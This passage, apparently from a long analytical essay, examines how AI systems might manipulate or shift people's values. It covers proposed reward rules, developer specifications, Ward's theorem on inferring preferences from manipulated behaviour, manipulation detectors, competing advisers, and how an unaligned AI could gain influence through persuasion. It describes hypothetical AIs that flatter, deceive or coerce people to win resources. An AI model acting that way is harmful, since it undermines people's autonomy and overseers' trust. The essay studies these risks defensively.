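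| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Weaker AI, and some influence still pays | Institute |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Everyone he could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | May allow the AI to do nothing | Possibly neither |

Under five of the eight rules, the AI sends the money to the institute. Two of these, natural shifts and constrained real-time reward, are meant to stop an AI from influencing its user. They fail here because Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The director would have converted Henrik even then, so the conversion counts as part of Henrik's natural development. The constrained rule would even forbid the AI to talk Henrik out of his new devotion. A designer could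 instead use a Henrik who had never met the director as the baseline, but then the AI would need to know which people in Henrik's life were manipulators.

Privileged reward, which includes the idealized design, has a further problem: even when the designers choose well, an AI that serves one fixed version of a person can turn him into someone who rejects that version. In the paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his AI takes this ambition as the correct standard and encourages him, he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him, and he loses 10 points per step by his new standards.

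Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the AI influence people only when every reward function they could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. If each version of Henrik would rather leave the $100,000 in the fund than see it go to the other's cause, the AI can't give the money to the institute, but it can't buy the children's nets either.

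Shortening the AI's planning horizon is not a dependable remedy either. It would stop the AI from converting Bob, since the AI benefits from that only from the third step onward. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a recommender system with a short horizon will keep serving it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

According to the paper, existing recommender systems that maximize clicks over time resemble the real-time rule. Standard training of chatbots on human ratings resembles the final-reward rule, because people rate a response after it has had its effect on them. Neither kind of training gives weight to what the person would have said before that effect.

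The paper also gives a reason to think that no better formula will be found. Diana, tired and scrolling on the couch, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after it does, she is glad and wants more nudges. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that the numbers are incomplete and that the missing facts belong in the model, but they doubt that anyone could gather all the relevant facts in practice.

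If Henrik had given up on nets after a month of careful reading, his preferences before and after might also be identical to those in the manipulation case. To treat the two cases differently, the AI needs information about how the change happened and a view about which kinds of change are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do so. Their examples are deliberately simple and prove that each rule can fail, but not that it would fail often.

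### What developers ask of today's assistants

Real assistants don't follow any one of the four designs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models, rejects "naive instruction-following". Claude should attend to users' immediate desires and the deeper goals behind them. It should also respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, while giving weight to their long-term flourishing. The document allows people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Anthropic describes manipulation, flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism as disrespectful.

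These passages suggest different responses on day 11. Concern for Henrik's flourishing might lead Claude to ask what had happened and to mention the children who would go without nets. But how he spends his own charitable fund is well within his purview. Similarly, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Anthropic wants Claude to voice its concerns and then do as the user wishes. Claude would most likely ask a polite question and then make the transfer to the institute. Anthropic admits that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult, and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

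The constitution is much firmer about attempts to control the AI directly. If Henrik shares an email from the director that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not commands, because the director isn't one of its principals. If the director instead persuades Henrik, and Henrik types the same instructions himself, they come from a principal, so this rule doesn't protect against them.

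OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts more weight on instructions. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, tells them to follow a chain of command and lists preventing serious harm to users and others among the company's goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the models should follow this chain rather than pursue humanity's benefit on their own, and gives human autonomy as the reason. This keeps an AI from overruling Henrik just because it has its own opinion about charity, but it also gives the AI little reason to resist an order that the director manipulated him into giving, unless the gift would do serious harm.

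A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no test of whether assistants go along with a user whom a third party has manipulated. Among the closest is *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support human agency. In one test, an assistant loses five points for directly pressuring users to abandon a value they have stated, and three for subtler tactics such as unsolicited counterarguments. In another, it loses seven points if it says nothing about a user's factual error, and ten if it repeats the error as fact. By these standards, a good assistant would correct any falsehood that Henrik had picked up from the director but would lose points for arguing against his new devotion. The scoring therefore suits a manipulator who changes a person's values instead of planting false beliefs.

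*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines the opposite danger, that an assistant will keep following a user's earlier direction after the user has revised it. An assistant that switched to the institute as soon as Henrik asked would respect the kind of user control this study is about.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that points out a manipulative AI's tactics to the people talking to it. Its results suggest that awareness alone is a poor measure of protection, because a user may recognize that an AI is manipulative and still follow its advice. Henrik might likewise admit that the director flattered him and want to fund the institute anyway. An AI that told him about the flattery and then served his current preferences would still send the money.

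A direct test could give an assistant the same sincere request from Henrik after two different histories. In one, the director flattered him into making it, and in the other, he changed his mind after careful reading. An assistant that complied in both cases would let the director influence its actions by manipulating Henrik, while one that resisted in both would hold Henrik to his old views even after he had carefully reconsidered them.

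## Could the AI protect its principal from manipulation?

On day 9, before he meets the director, Henrik doesn't want anyone to flatter him out of his charitable fund, so an AI that tries to do what he wants should try to prevent that. A commenter raised this objection with Dai in 2018. The commenter argued that if Dai thinks it wrong to corrupt people's values, an AI aligned with him would think so too. The AI would also be much smarter than Dai, so it would foresee dangers he had already thought of.

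The objection defeats the simplest version of the argument, in which the AI does nothing until its principal's values have changed. Henrik's AI could look into the director's past and find that he had courted six other donors in the same way. It could correct any false claims about bed nets. If Henrik agreed on day 9, it could also hold every gift above $50,000 for 30 days. Good human advisers already take such precautions, which would stop a manipulator who relied on haste or a false identity.

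However, this protection depends on the principal wanting it. Dai answered that other people may not think of the danger, or may worry about it less than he does, and that under some designs their AIs would share their lack of concern. He also doubted that an AI could fully protect someone who did worry. It would face choices that it couldn't settle alone, and it might not know how to ask for guidance without distorting its principal's values by asking. It might be so cautious that it was paralysed or made many poor decisions because they seemed safe, or it might be less cautious and corrupt its principal despite trying hard not to.

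The manipulator can also start by weakening Henrik's wish for protection. The director might tell Henrik that his AI treats him like a child and drives his friends away. If Henrik comes to resent the AI's warnings, he will tell it to stop, and an AI that serves his current preferences will obey. The director can then start talking about the institute. The 30-day rule would survive this only if Henrik couldn't cancel it, but then it would also delay gifts he had good reasons to make quickly.

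### Why attack may be easier than defence

Even with a willing principal, the AI has to recognize manipulation. Dai argued that this is harder than manipulating someone. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in the attacker's favour, and AIs learn well when they have a clear measure of success. A defender has no such measure, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful information or discussion.

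Suppose the institute's AI tries two approaches on 10,000 donors each. The first brings in 300 gifts and the second 420, so the AI keeps the second and tries variations on it. It can do this without working out why the approach works, or whether it relies on honest argument or trickery. A defender with transcripts of the same conversations would have to label each one as honest or manipulative before training an AI to tell them apart. The donors couldn't provide reliable labels, because those the institute had manipulated most successfully might be the most convinced that the conversation was honest.

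Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), an article about AI tools that help people find the truth, describes a similar difficulty. Developers may struggle to make such tools excellent without a way to assess their quality. They can use human judgement, but this becomes disproportionately expensive as AIs do more of the other research work.

The attacker's advantage is smaller for deep and lasting changes. The director can see a donation the same day, but he would have to wait five years to learn whether Henrik still cared about the institute by then. He also can't rerun a failed conversation with Henrik, so he has to practise on other people. A company whose AI talks to millions of users has plenty of people to practise on. *Project ideas* (Finnveden, 2024) points out that an AI could gain vastly more experience of conversation and persuasion than any human has ever had.

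### Whether people can notice for themselves

The researcher who told Dai that people can reason explicitly about their reactions was proposing a defence that needs no AI. Henrik might feel drawn to the institute, ask himself why, and realize that he had heard plenty of compliments but few results. The researcher added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail on pictures that differ only slightly from their training images.

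Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he thought it could often be wrong in the short or medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people reason well enough to get there. Some arguments may be extremely persuasive and still wrong. Intuition and reasoning also fail to check each other when both err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe, or when they trust one so much that they ignore the other. And if Henrik notices that the two conflict, he still has to decide what to do about his fund while confused about his values.

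A commenter on a later proposal for defensive tools suggested that humans have long been under evolutionary pressure to deceive one another and to resist deception. If so, people should have at least some resistance to manipulators of roughly human ability, and any trick that reliably worked on them would probably require superhuman skill. The commenter was unsure how much this resistance would help against something far smarter than a person.

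Explicit reasoning may expose a fake study, but Henrik could examine a new friendship, find nothing false in it, and still come to value the institute because his friends do.

### Where useful argument ends and manipulation begins

A clear definition of manipulation would give the AI something to look for. One candidate is Ward's, under which manipulation must leave the target worse off. In the discussion of his work, one commenter dismissed a cruder definition that counts anything affecting a person's brain as manipulation, because it would forbid all communication. Another commenter thought Ward's condition solved this problem.

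The first commenter disagreed, arguing that someone who could foresee every consequence would see that every action makes somebody worse off. They conceded that the definition might work for a message to one person, if only that person's interests count, but maintained that it covers almost all communication with groups. Suppose a doctor on the radio advises 10,000 listeners to have their blood pressure checked, and one of them crashes his car on the way to the clinic. Her advice meets the definition because it influenced what he did and left him worse off.

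One could change the definition to consider only the effects a speaker could expect. The doctor would then be innocent, since she could expect each listener to benefit. But the definition would still apply to a teacher who assigns a difficult book to 30 pupils, knowing that it will probably waste the time of two or three. An AI that blocked every message likely to harm somebody in its audience would block most lessons and public debates.

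Other definitions have different problems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) groups the criteria proposed in earlier work under incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives and intent don't distinguish the director from an honest fundraiser, who also benefits from Henrik's gift and plans how to get it. Covertness would distinguish them only if Henrik failed to notice the flattery. Researchers also can't rely on asking people whether an AI influenced them covertly, because people may misunderstand how the system works and the question itself may encourage them to answer yes.

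To judge harm, the AI has to compare Henrik with how he would otherwise have been. If it compares him with his initial state, it will treat every significant change as harmful, whether the change came from the director or from reading a good book, and protect him equally firmly from both.

An AI might not need a formal definition of manipulation. The first commenter noted that developers could train it on human judgements about what counts as manipulative, much as email filters learn to recognize spam from examples. This might work well against ordinary manipulators. A more capable manipulator would look for approaches that people don't recognize as manipulative, and an AI trained on human judgements would probably miss those too.

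### What behaviour reveals about a manipulated person

If the AI can't recognize manipulation directly, it might try to infer from Henrik's behaviour what he really wants. Ward proved a theorem about when this is impossible. It concerns a target with some reward function, which represents his real preferences, and a manipulator who decides how he will behave. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The manipulator can make any target behave in any way.
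2. The manipulator doesn't care which target behaves in which way.

Under these assumptions, an observer can learn nothing about a target's real preferences from his behaviour. The manipulator determines what the observer sees (the first assumption) and has no reason to treat a target differently because of his preferences (the second), so targets with different preferences would look the same to the observer.

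For example, suppose the director wants five of his ten donors to give money and the other five to sign a public letter. He can get any donor to do either and doesn't care who does which, so he draws lots. Henrik's AI initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Henrik would really rather give money than sign. It then sees him give money. Because the lot decided this, the AI should still think the chance is 20%. If nobody had influenced Henrik, the gift would have raised it to 100%.

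It matters that tasks are assigned by lot, because a director who didn't care who did what might let the donors choose, and their choices would reveal their preferences. To learn nothing, the AI must also have no reason to think the director's choices are related to what the donors want.

Ward notes that manipulators often can't control people completely, so behaviour may still reveal something. Suppose the director controls Henrik with probability ½ and otherwise Henrik does as he likes. He gives money with probability ¾ if he prefers to give, and ¼ if he prefers to sign. After seeing the gift, the AI should put the chance that he prefers to give at

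(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 43%.

The calculation is the same if the director has complete control over people but the AI thinks there is only an even chance that he has approached Henrik. The AI therefore loses information even if the director never approached Henrik. Ward also points out that an observer who can't tell whether someone is being manipulated has reason to doubt that person's behaviour, whether or not they are.

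Without the second assumption, a person's behaviour can reveal something about their preferences even if the manipulator has complete control. If people who already like giving money are easier to steer towards it, the director will choose them for that task, so a gift becomes evidence of a real preference. But the AI can use this evidence only if it knows how the director chooses. To protect Henrik, it therefore needs information beyond his present behaviour, such as records from before day 10 or knowledge of the director's methods.

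### Giving the manipulator a reason to hold back

Ward tries to remove the incentive to manipulate by building into each AI a "shared value prior", the assumption that all humans have similar reward functions. An AI that is still learning what its own human wants could then also learn from other people. In the vaccine game, the AI that might have poisoned the other human would have a reason to leave her alone and watch what she chose. Ward adds that if the assumption is true, developers would have a selfish reason to adopt it, because their AIs would learn their own users' preferences faster.

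The AI leaves the other human alone only while observing her is worth more to it than silencing her. If silencing her would gain it 50 doses of its preferred vaccine and what it could learn by watching her is worth 80, it will watch. Once it has learned most of what she can teach it, further observation may be worth only 5 doses, and the AI gains more by poisoning her. For this reason, a commenter called the remedy "a temporary solution at best" and was wary of building a possibly false assumption into AIs for a short-lived benefit.

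Ward agreed that both problems were real and wasn't sure he endorsed the remedy himself. He suggested that an AI might stay uncertain longer if its human was also unsure what she wanted, or if her preferences changed over time. He also listed other weaknesses. Influence may be worth more than observation from the start. Some manipulation is informative, since a threat shows how much the target will give up to avoid harm. An AI that values information may also interrogate people relentlessly.

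Another commenter observed that an AI with many people to learn from could watch some of them and manipulate the rest. Ward added that a single manipulator could then spoil the evidence for everyone, because nobody could learn from a target someone else had manipulated.

A more basic limitation is that the remedy can protect Henrik only if it is installed in the manipulator's AI rather than in his own. The director already knows that he wants the money, so he would learn nothing by leaving Henrik alone. The same is true of an unaligned AI with a fixed goal.

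### Keeping other people away

Since Henrik can't rely on manipulators to restrain themselves, he might avoid them. Dai considered cutting off all outside contact, even with other humans, because any of them might be repeating what somebody else's AI had told them to say. He thought this would badly harm a person's moral development. Isolation would protect Henrik from the director, but it would also keep him from hearing about a better way to prevent malaria.

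Henrik's AI could instead filter what reaches him. Finnveden thinks this could be crucial for defending people against outside persuasion, but warns that it could also lock in their views. If Henrik asks his AI to keep out anything that might weaken his commitment to bed nets, it will block good criticism along with flattery. If he asks it to block only manipulation, it will have to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and nobody has been able to define that difference.

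In 2021, Christiano proposed separating people's thinking from the struggle for power without stopping either. He used "deliberation" for how people work out what they want, including learning about the world, talking to each other and resolving disagreements, and "competition" for activities such as making money, campaigning, advertising and war. Two rivals could agree to stop competing while they deliberate, but he thought this would be hard because they would also have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. They could instead let their AIs compete for them and keep them safe, then decide later how to use the influence they had gained.

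Christiano admitted that persuasion limits this plan. People need to talk to reconcile their wishes and learn from experiences they haven't had. But the same conversations let them select what they tell each other, make misleading statements and play on each other's fears. Each side also has a motive to become smarter sooner to manipulate the other, and that motive might push it to hand decisions to an AI it shouldn't trust. He didn't think intent alignment solved this problem and wasn't sure any clean answer existed.

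The two sides could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time. They might still trade, but they couldn't really learn from each other. When they met again, neither would know whether the other had spent the time preparing to manipulate them. Christiano suggested that they might share detailed records of their histories, or join new communities whose origins everyone could trust, but he called such approaches exotic. One commenter feared that small groups with high trust would keep deliberating well but couldn't pass on what they learned, because outsiders would suspect manipulation.

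Another commenter thought competition would keep interfering with deliberation. As technology and conflict made the world stranger, an AI might no longer be able to tell what its principal intended, and the principal might not know either. Finding out would take more deliberation, during the same competition that the plan was supposed to shield deliberation from. The plan works better for people who already agree on a lot and can safely wait.

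Isolation from competition also has a drawback, because competition can discourage foolish ideas. Christiano was glad that some dysfunctional groups would probably lose influence to others with more accurate views. If those groups kept their resources regardless of how they reasoned, they could devote them to projects that nobody really liked. Dai went further and asked whether more than a few people know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. Christiano still favoured separating deliberation from competition on balance, but hoped to keep some safe forms of competition, such as countries trying to be better places to live.

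### Agreements and limits on commitments

If people keep talking to each other, they might agree to limit manipulation. Christiano suggested agreements against certain kinds of manipulation, either across a whole society or within communities that people choose to join. People might need to make these agreements early, before anyone uses manipulation to gain power over the rules. The agreements would also be politically difficult, because limits on advertising, for instance, take an advantage away from people with money to spend on it.

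Dai replied that a sane civilization would already have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, but that almost nobody was doing so in 2021. A narrow agreement doesn't require a full definition of manipulation. Charities could promise to disclose when a donor is talking to an AI, or to refuse large gifts within a month of first contact, and auditors could check either promise. This would rule out the quickest version of the director's plan, but he could still spend a year befriending Henrik.

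Christiano was most inclined towards a different intervention, "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might otherwise make possible. These would limit the damage after persuasion has succeeded. Henrik, for example, might be barred from permanently committing his whole fortune to the institute, so he could withdraw the unspent part if he later changed his mind. Such a rule might prevent arrangements like Clare Bronfman's irrevocable trust for Raniere's defence.

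This wouldn't recover money the institute had already spent, and it helps only if people eventually abandon the bad ideas others have talked them into. Christiano seemed fairly confident that most would, and Dai asked what evidence or mechanism justified that confidence. The restriction could also prevent Henrik from protecting himself. On day 9, he might want to bind his fund to malaria work so that nobody could talk him out of it later, but a law that voided all such commitments would void that one too.

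### AI tools that warn of manipulation

Defenders could also try to get the clear measure of success that Dai thought they lacked. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposes doing this with statements researchers know to be true or false. In a secure setting, they would train one AI to convince people of both true and false statements by whatever means worked. A second AI would study the conversations and describe the manipulative techniques in terms humans could understand. The researchers would then train simpler AIs to detect these techniques and warn people about them.

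Developers would repeat the process for each new generation of AI. They would keep the version trained to manipulate in the laboratory and release the detectors trained to spot its techniques. If another AI later came up with one of these techniques, the detectors would probably recognize it. Developers could also use the detectors during training, to reward AIs for methods of persuasion that work much better for true claims than for false ones.

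This answers part of Dai's argument, because defenders can now measure whether people with detectors are harder to fool. Davidson acknowledges that the approach wouldn't work for superintelligent AI, partly because humans might not be able to understand some techniques. A manipulator might also use a technique that never appeared in the tests, and a detector that looks for suspicious sentences will miss a manipulator who never says anything good about a rival. Experiments with human participants take time, and powerful techniques could leak before anyone had a defence against them. One commenter compared the research to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and doubted that anyone could train the public to resist the techniques without revealing them.

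Dai asked whether the method would work on philosophical topics, where researchers have no list of statements known to be true or false and no clear account of what makes an argument good. Finnveden replied that people could learn good habits of reasoning on questions where they can find out when they are wrong, and then apply those habits to other questions. Dai thought it plausible both that this would help and that philosophical reasoning depends partly on something people wouldn't learn from those questions.

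For the same reason, the tools would probably protect Henrik's beliefs better than his values. Researchers can test whether a conversation made people believe a false figure about malaria, but they have no correct answer for how much a person should care about malaria compared with a political institute. A detector trained on factual disputes might still recognize flattery or false urgency and warn Henrik, but he would have to want to act on the warning.

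### What competing advisers can guarantee

A person could also rely on several advisers with different interests and let them expose each other's manipulation. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that this can serve a user about as well as one perfectly aligned adviser, even if none of her advisers is well aligned with her.

In their model, the user chooses an action a without knowing the true state of the world, y, such as which disease a patient has. Her utility is u(a, y). Each of k advisers has some relevant information and its own utility function, U₁ to U_k, which depends on the same two things. The main condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' utilities comes close to hers:

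|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. The weights w are not negative, c is a constant, and ε is the permitted error.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI tries to help the patient but also favours its sponsor's drug. In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, each AI adds 3 points to the value of its sponsor's drug.

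| Drug | Value to the patient | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C | Advisers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Drug A is best for the patient, but adviser B would prefer the doctor to prescribe drug B, and adviser C would prefer drug C. Still, the advisers' average is always one point above the patient's value, so the condition holds exactly. If adviser B misleads the doctor into prescribing drug B, adviser A gets 5 points instead of 9 and adviser C gets 5 instead of 6, so both have a reason to show the doctor the evidence for drug A. More generally, when the condition holds exactly, any outcome that is worse for the user must also be worse for at least one adviser.

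Collina and colleagues turn this idea into three results about equilibria, in which no adviser can gain by changing only its own approach. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, she does just as well in every equilibrium with the misaligned advisers. Under a weaker assumption about what she could learn, she does nearly as well if she reports her expectations honestly and picks the better action usually but not always. She also does nearly as well, without further assumptions about how information is distributed, if she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one.

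They also tested how easily the main condition might hold. A language model with a particular prompt stood in for a human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, while up to 100 rephrased versions of the prompt stood in for imperfect AIs. The best weighted combination of the AIs matched the "human" substantially better than any single AI. The same pattern appeared with film ratings and people's answers to opinion surveys. However, the rephrased prompts were all attempts to express the same values, so their errors had a good chance of cancelling out. Real advisers may share a bias, which averaging wouldn't remove. For instance, every company in the example might gain from prescribing some drug when rest would be better.

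The model also assumes that the user's utility function is fixed. Conversation can change what the doctor believes about the patient's disease, but not what she wants for him. Competing advisers may therefore expose lies, such as the story that Ruth's street will close to traffic, but the result doesn't cover an adviser who changes what Ruth cares about.

Suppose adviser B changes the doctor's values so that she cares about the success of drug B's maker exactly as much as the adviser does. Her utility function is then identical to adviser B's. The main condition still holds, because a combination that gives adviser B all the weight matches her new preferences perfectly. If the theorem's other assumptions also hold, competition will help her prescribe drug B.

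## Why can people not simply copy the manipulator's strategy?

If Henrik can't fully protect himself from the director, he could try to copy the director's strategy. His AI could look for supporters of the political institute and persuade them to support malaria work instead. By the logic of strategy-stealing, a method both sides can use shouldn't favour either, so persuasion would leave each person's share of influence unchanged.

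Copying the manipulator's strategy works if everyone is equally persuasive and equally easy to persuade. Suppose 100 parties each hold 1% of the world's influence, and every year each party loses 2% of what it holds, or 0.02 percentage points, because others win over some of its people. If the other parties share these losses equally, each party also gains 0.02 points a year and its share stays at 1%. Luck would make some parties grow and others shrink, but each party's expected share would still be 1%, and the strategy-stealing argument is only about expected shares.

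Now suppose one of the 100 parties is an unaligned AI that can persuade others but whose own goal nobody can change. It still gains 0.02 points in the first year and loses nothing, so the 99 human parties together are 0.02 points worse off. The loss is small, but it recurs, and the AI can use some of its gains for further persuasion.

Gains and losses cancel only if both sides have minds that others can change, their messages are equally persuasive, and they are equally willing to manipulate others and to spend resources on their own defence.

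Equally good AIs don't guarantee any of this. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a formal test of whether an AI is compatible with strategy-stealing, which asks whether it is about equally good at pursuing every goal that people might give it. To apply the test, rank all possible actions by how well they serve a goal U. Then find the smallest fraction q for which a random choice from the top q of the ranking would serve U at least as well as the AI does. The AI's optimization power for that goal is

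opt_U = −log₂ q.

An AI scores 10 for a goal if it does as well as a random choice from the best 1/1,024 of actions. It passes if its scores vary little from goal to goal. Hubinger was worried about AIs that are much better at making money for a company than at improving the world.

Ruth's AI might score 10 for running her bakeries and 10 for advancing the property company's scheme. It would pass the test, and once the company had won Ruth over, it would advance the scheme as skilfully as it had run the bakeries. An AI that was good only at running bakeries would fail the test, but the company would gain much less by winning over its owner.

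### Whose mind is there to change?

Unlike Ruth's AI, the paperclip AI has no principal whom a rival could persuade. Human groups can copy its persuasion campaign against one another, but they can't use it to win influence back from the AI. When two people compete through faithful AIs, both can use the strategy, because each AI has a principal whom the other side can try to persuade.

Machine goals may have weak points too. Somebody could break into the paperclip AI and rewrite its goal, or corrupt the training of its successors. A rival might find strange inputs that cause it to misjudge what counts as a paperclip. Dai's argument that human values are fragile began as a comparison with this weakness in machines. Christiano makes a related point about physical threats. Humans depend on ecosystems that an AI could wreck, but machines depend on complicated infrastructure, and he leaves open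 which is the greater liability.

But people also rely on AIs, so they share most of these weak points. A trick that corrupts the paperclip AI might well corrupt Ruth's AI too. Ruth herself is an additional target, so Christiano says an AI that serves a person has a big extra liability.

An aligned AI's principal is also a safeguard, since she may notice tampering and have her AI restored. If somebody changes the paperclip AI's goal, the altered AI has no reason to want its old goal back, and it has no principal to complain. An unaligned AI may therefore be easier to ruin permanently by tampering, although a person with an aligned AI is easier to capture by persuasion. Which weakness matters more depends on whether it is harder to break into a capable AI or to convert a person, and nobody knows which will be harder with future systems.

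People could also try to copy the AI's fixed goal. If Henrik bound his fund to bed nets on day 9, the director would gain nothing by converting him. Making a person's present values binding on their later choices is called lock-in. It would protect Henrik in the same way the fixed goal protects the AI, but he would lose the flexibility that the strategy-stealing assumption was supposed to preserve.

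Christiano considered putting people in cold storage and reviving them later, which would delay the decision without exposing anyone to danger. He had physical threats in mind, but storage would also protect people from persuasion while it lasted. However, stored people can't think about what they want, so they would wake with the same unanswered questions and be just as easy to persuade. Christiano thought the option was workable, that most people would be very unhappy in a world that needed it, and that the need would almost certainly never arise.

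### When one message persuades better than another

Even if every party has a principal, some values may be easier to talk people into than others. Christiano calls this asymmetric persuasion and credits Dai with emphasizing it. In Christiano's example, people might be easier to convince of a simple ideology like "maximize the complexity of the universe" than of more complex and subtle values.

Suppose two camps have equal numbers, equal budgets and identical AIs. One promotes complexity and the other a subtle mixture of freedom, happiness and respect for tradition. Each camp's AI talks to 1,000 members of the other camp. The complexity camp wins 30 converts and the other camp wins 10, so complexity gains 20 people overall. The losing camp can copy its rival's timing, tone and choice of targets, but not its message, because anyone it converted to complexity would be working for the rival's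 cause.

Christiano thinks this is more important than the vulnerability of principals itself, because it matters before powerful AI exists. It also doesn't require an unaligned AI, since people alone can spread an ideology that outcompetes everyone else's.

The example is hypothetical, and it isn't obvious that simple ideologies would win. A slogan is easy to repeat, but most people already care about their families and about fairness, and many would find cosmic complexity a ridiculous thing to live for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed persuasion and other possible asymmetries in a 2025 talk on whether good values can compete. A listener objected that many of these asymmetries could favour either side. Carlsmith conceded that it was slightly unfair to pick, from all possible values, the ones that would beat his own, since those might not be among the actual competitors.

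That is some comfort if ideologies arise haphazardly, but less if AIs can invent thousands of them, test them on people and promote whichever spreads fastest, because such a search would find the dangerous competitors if they exist.

Asymmetric persuasion does harm when a message's success has little to do with its merits. If Henrik's AI wins more people over to bed nets because the evidence for them is better, the asymmetry is not a problem, since the stronger argument should win in a good discussion.

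An unaligned AI can choose its message more freely than the two camps can. It only needs people to give it resources, not to share its values, so it can try any message that might persuade them to do so. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A human group that just wanted money could be equally flexible, but a group that wants others to share its values has to argue for those values.

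### Who can afford to stop listening?

Dai claims that simplicity helps with defence as well as attack. He thinks AIs with simple goals have a substantial advantage over AIs whose users have complicated values and are unsure about them. So do AIs that serve people who believe their own values are simple, such as people who only want to maximize the complexity of the universe, the level of technology or the glory of their god. These people don't think they need further moral development, so they can tell their AIs to block every outside message that might change their values. Dai said he couldn't do the same because he was still working out what to value.

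People with settled values could block messages and still benefit from warnings, business offers and scientific news, because their AIs could read all of this and act on it without passing it on. They would need to personally consider only messages about what to want, and people who feel certain of their values think they can do without those.

In this argument, the defence against manipulation comes mostly from certainty. A person who is sure of their complicated values would be just as willing to stop listening as someone with a single aim. Someone with one simple aim may also doubt it and want to hear objections. Simplicity probably matters more for spreading an ideology and explaining it to an AI.

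People who block every message may also be making a mistake. If good arguments would have changed their minds, they lose something by the standards they would have adopted. Dai thinks not caring about the corruption of one's values is probably an error, and he would like people's AIs to help them correct it. But the mistake doesn't make people who block messages weaker competitors, because they don't notice the loss and their AIs keep gathering resources. Nobody can recruit them, and they can still recruit people who are listening.

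### Scruples and solitude

Even if both sides can manipulate people, they may not both be willing to. The paperclip AI will deceive Ruth's neighbours if that produces more paperclips, but Ruth may forbid her AI to deceive them. If deception works better than honest argument, her side loses influence because of her scruples.

Some people would relax their scruples about manipulation in a conflict. Dai wrote that he wouldn't want to corrupt the values of people who roughly shared his moral outlook, but he might accept manipulating someone whose values were very likely wrong, especially if that person was trying to manipulate him. But he was troubled that such people could defend themselves so much more easily.

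The paperclip AI does not act for any person whom human groups could convert, so if every group abandoned its scruples, they would mostly manipulate each other. They might compete with the AI more effectively for undecided people. But the best manipulators' values would survive, whereas people had wanted to keep their influence so that they could decide in peace how to use it.

Concern about damage can be a handicap too. Dai illustrated this with a game in which two players, A and B, compete and at most one can win:

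- A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a loss for both players at 0.
- B values its own victory at 3 and every other outcome at 0.
- A moves first. A can press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of making both players lose, or it can pass or surrender.
- If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If A passes, B will press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders immediately. Both players have the same button with the same odds, and A moves first, but A gives up because it dislikes mutual ruin more than B's victory.

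Dai meant the game to apply to conflict in general. In a contest of persuasion, the button could stand for a campaign that wins many converts but might leave the whole public unable to think clearly. A party that cared about public reasoning might let its rival win rather than risk that. The result depends on the numbers, since A would press the button if it valued B's victory at less than 1.8. It also depends on both players being able to lose, which violates Taylor's assumption of a fixed total.

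People must also be willing to defend themselves. Christiano thinks persuasion is in one way easier to resist than physical attack, because people can stop talking to others except under tightly controlled conditions. But he doubts they would do this. Most people would be fairly happy to stay away from a plague, but they would lose much more by cutting themselves off from other people. The paperclip AI would not have this problem, because it has no friends to lose.

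One researcher who thinks the assumption mostly holds once alignment is solved made a similar concession. He wrote that copying a rival's strategy might, in principle, require people to stay in a sealed bunker and limit their exposure to outside ideas. If so, people could preserve their influence this way, but few would choose to.

The same problem arises whenever people want things besides long-run influence. Christiano imagines an unaligned AI with 1% of resources that spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on it. The AI then does 1/10.9 of the spending, so it could end up with roughly 9% of the influence rather than 1%. He expects this to be a one-time advantage that a majority might take back, for instance by taxing savers. He also thinks most short-term wishes are compatible with defence and gathering resources, though he isn't confident.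 The wish to talk openly with other people seems harder to reconcile with defence than most.

The table compares the positions of different parties in a contest of persuasion.

| Party | Can others convert its principal? | Can it still revise its aims? | Main cost of its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI with a fixed goal | It has no principal | No | None by its own standards |
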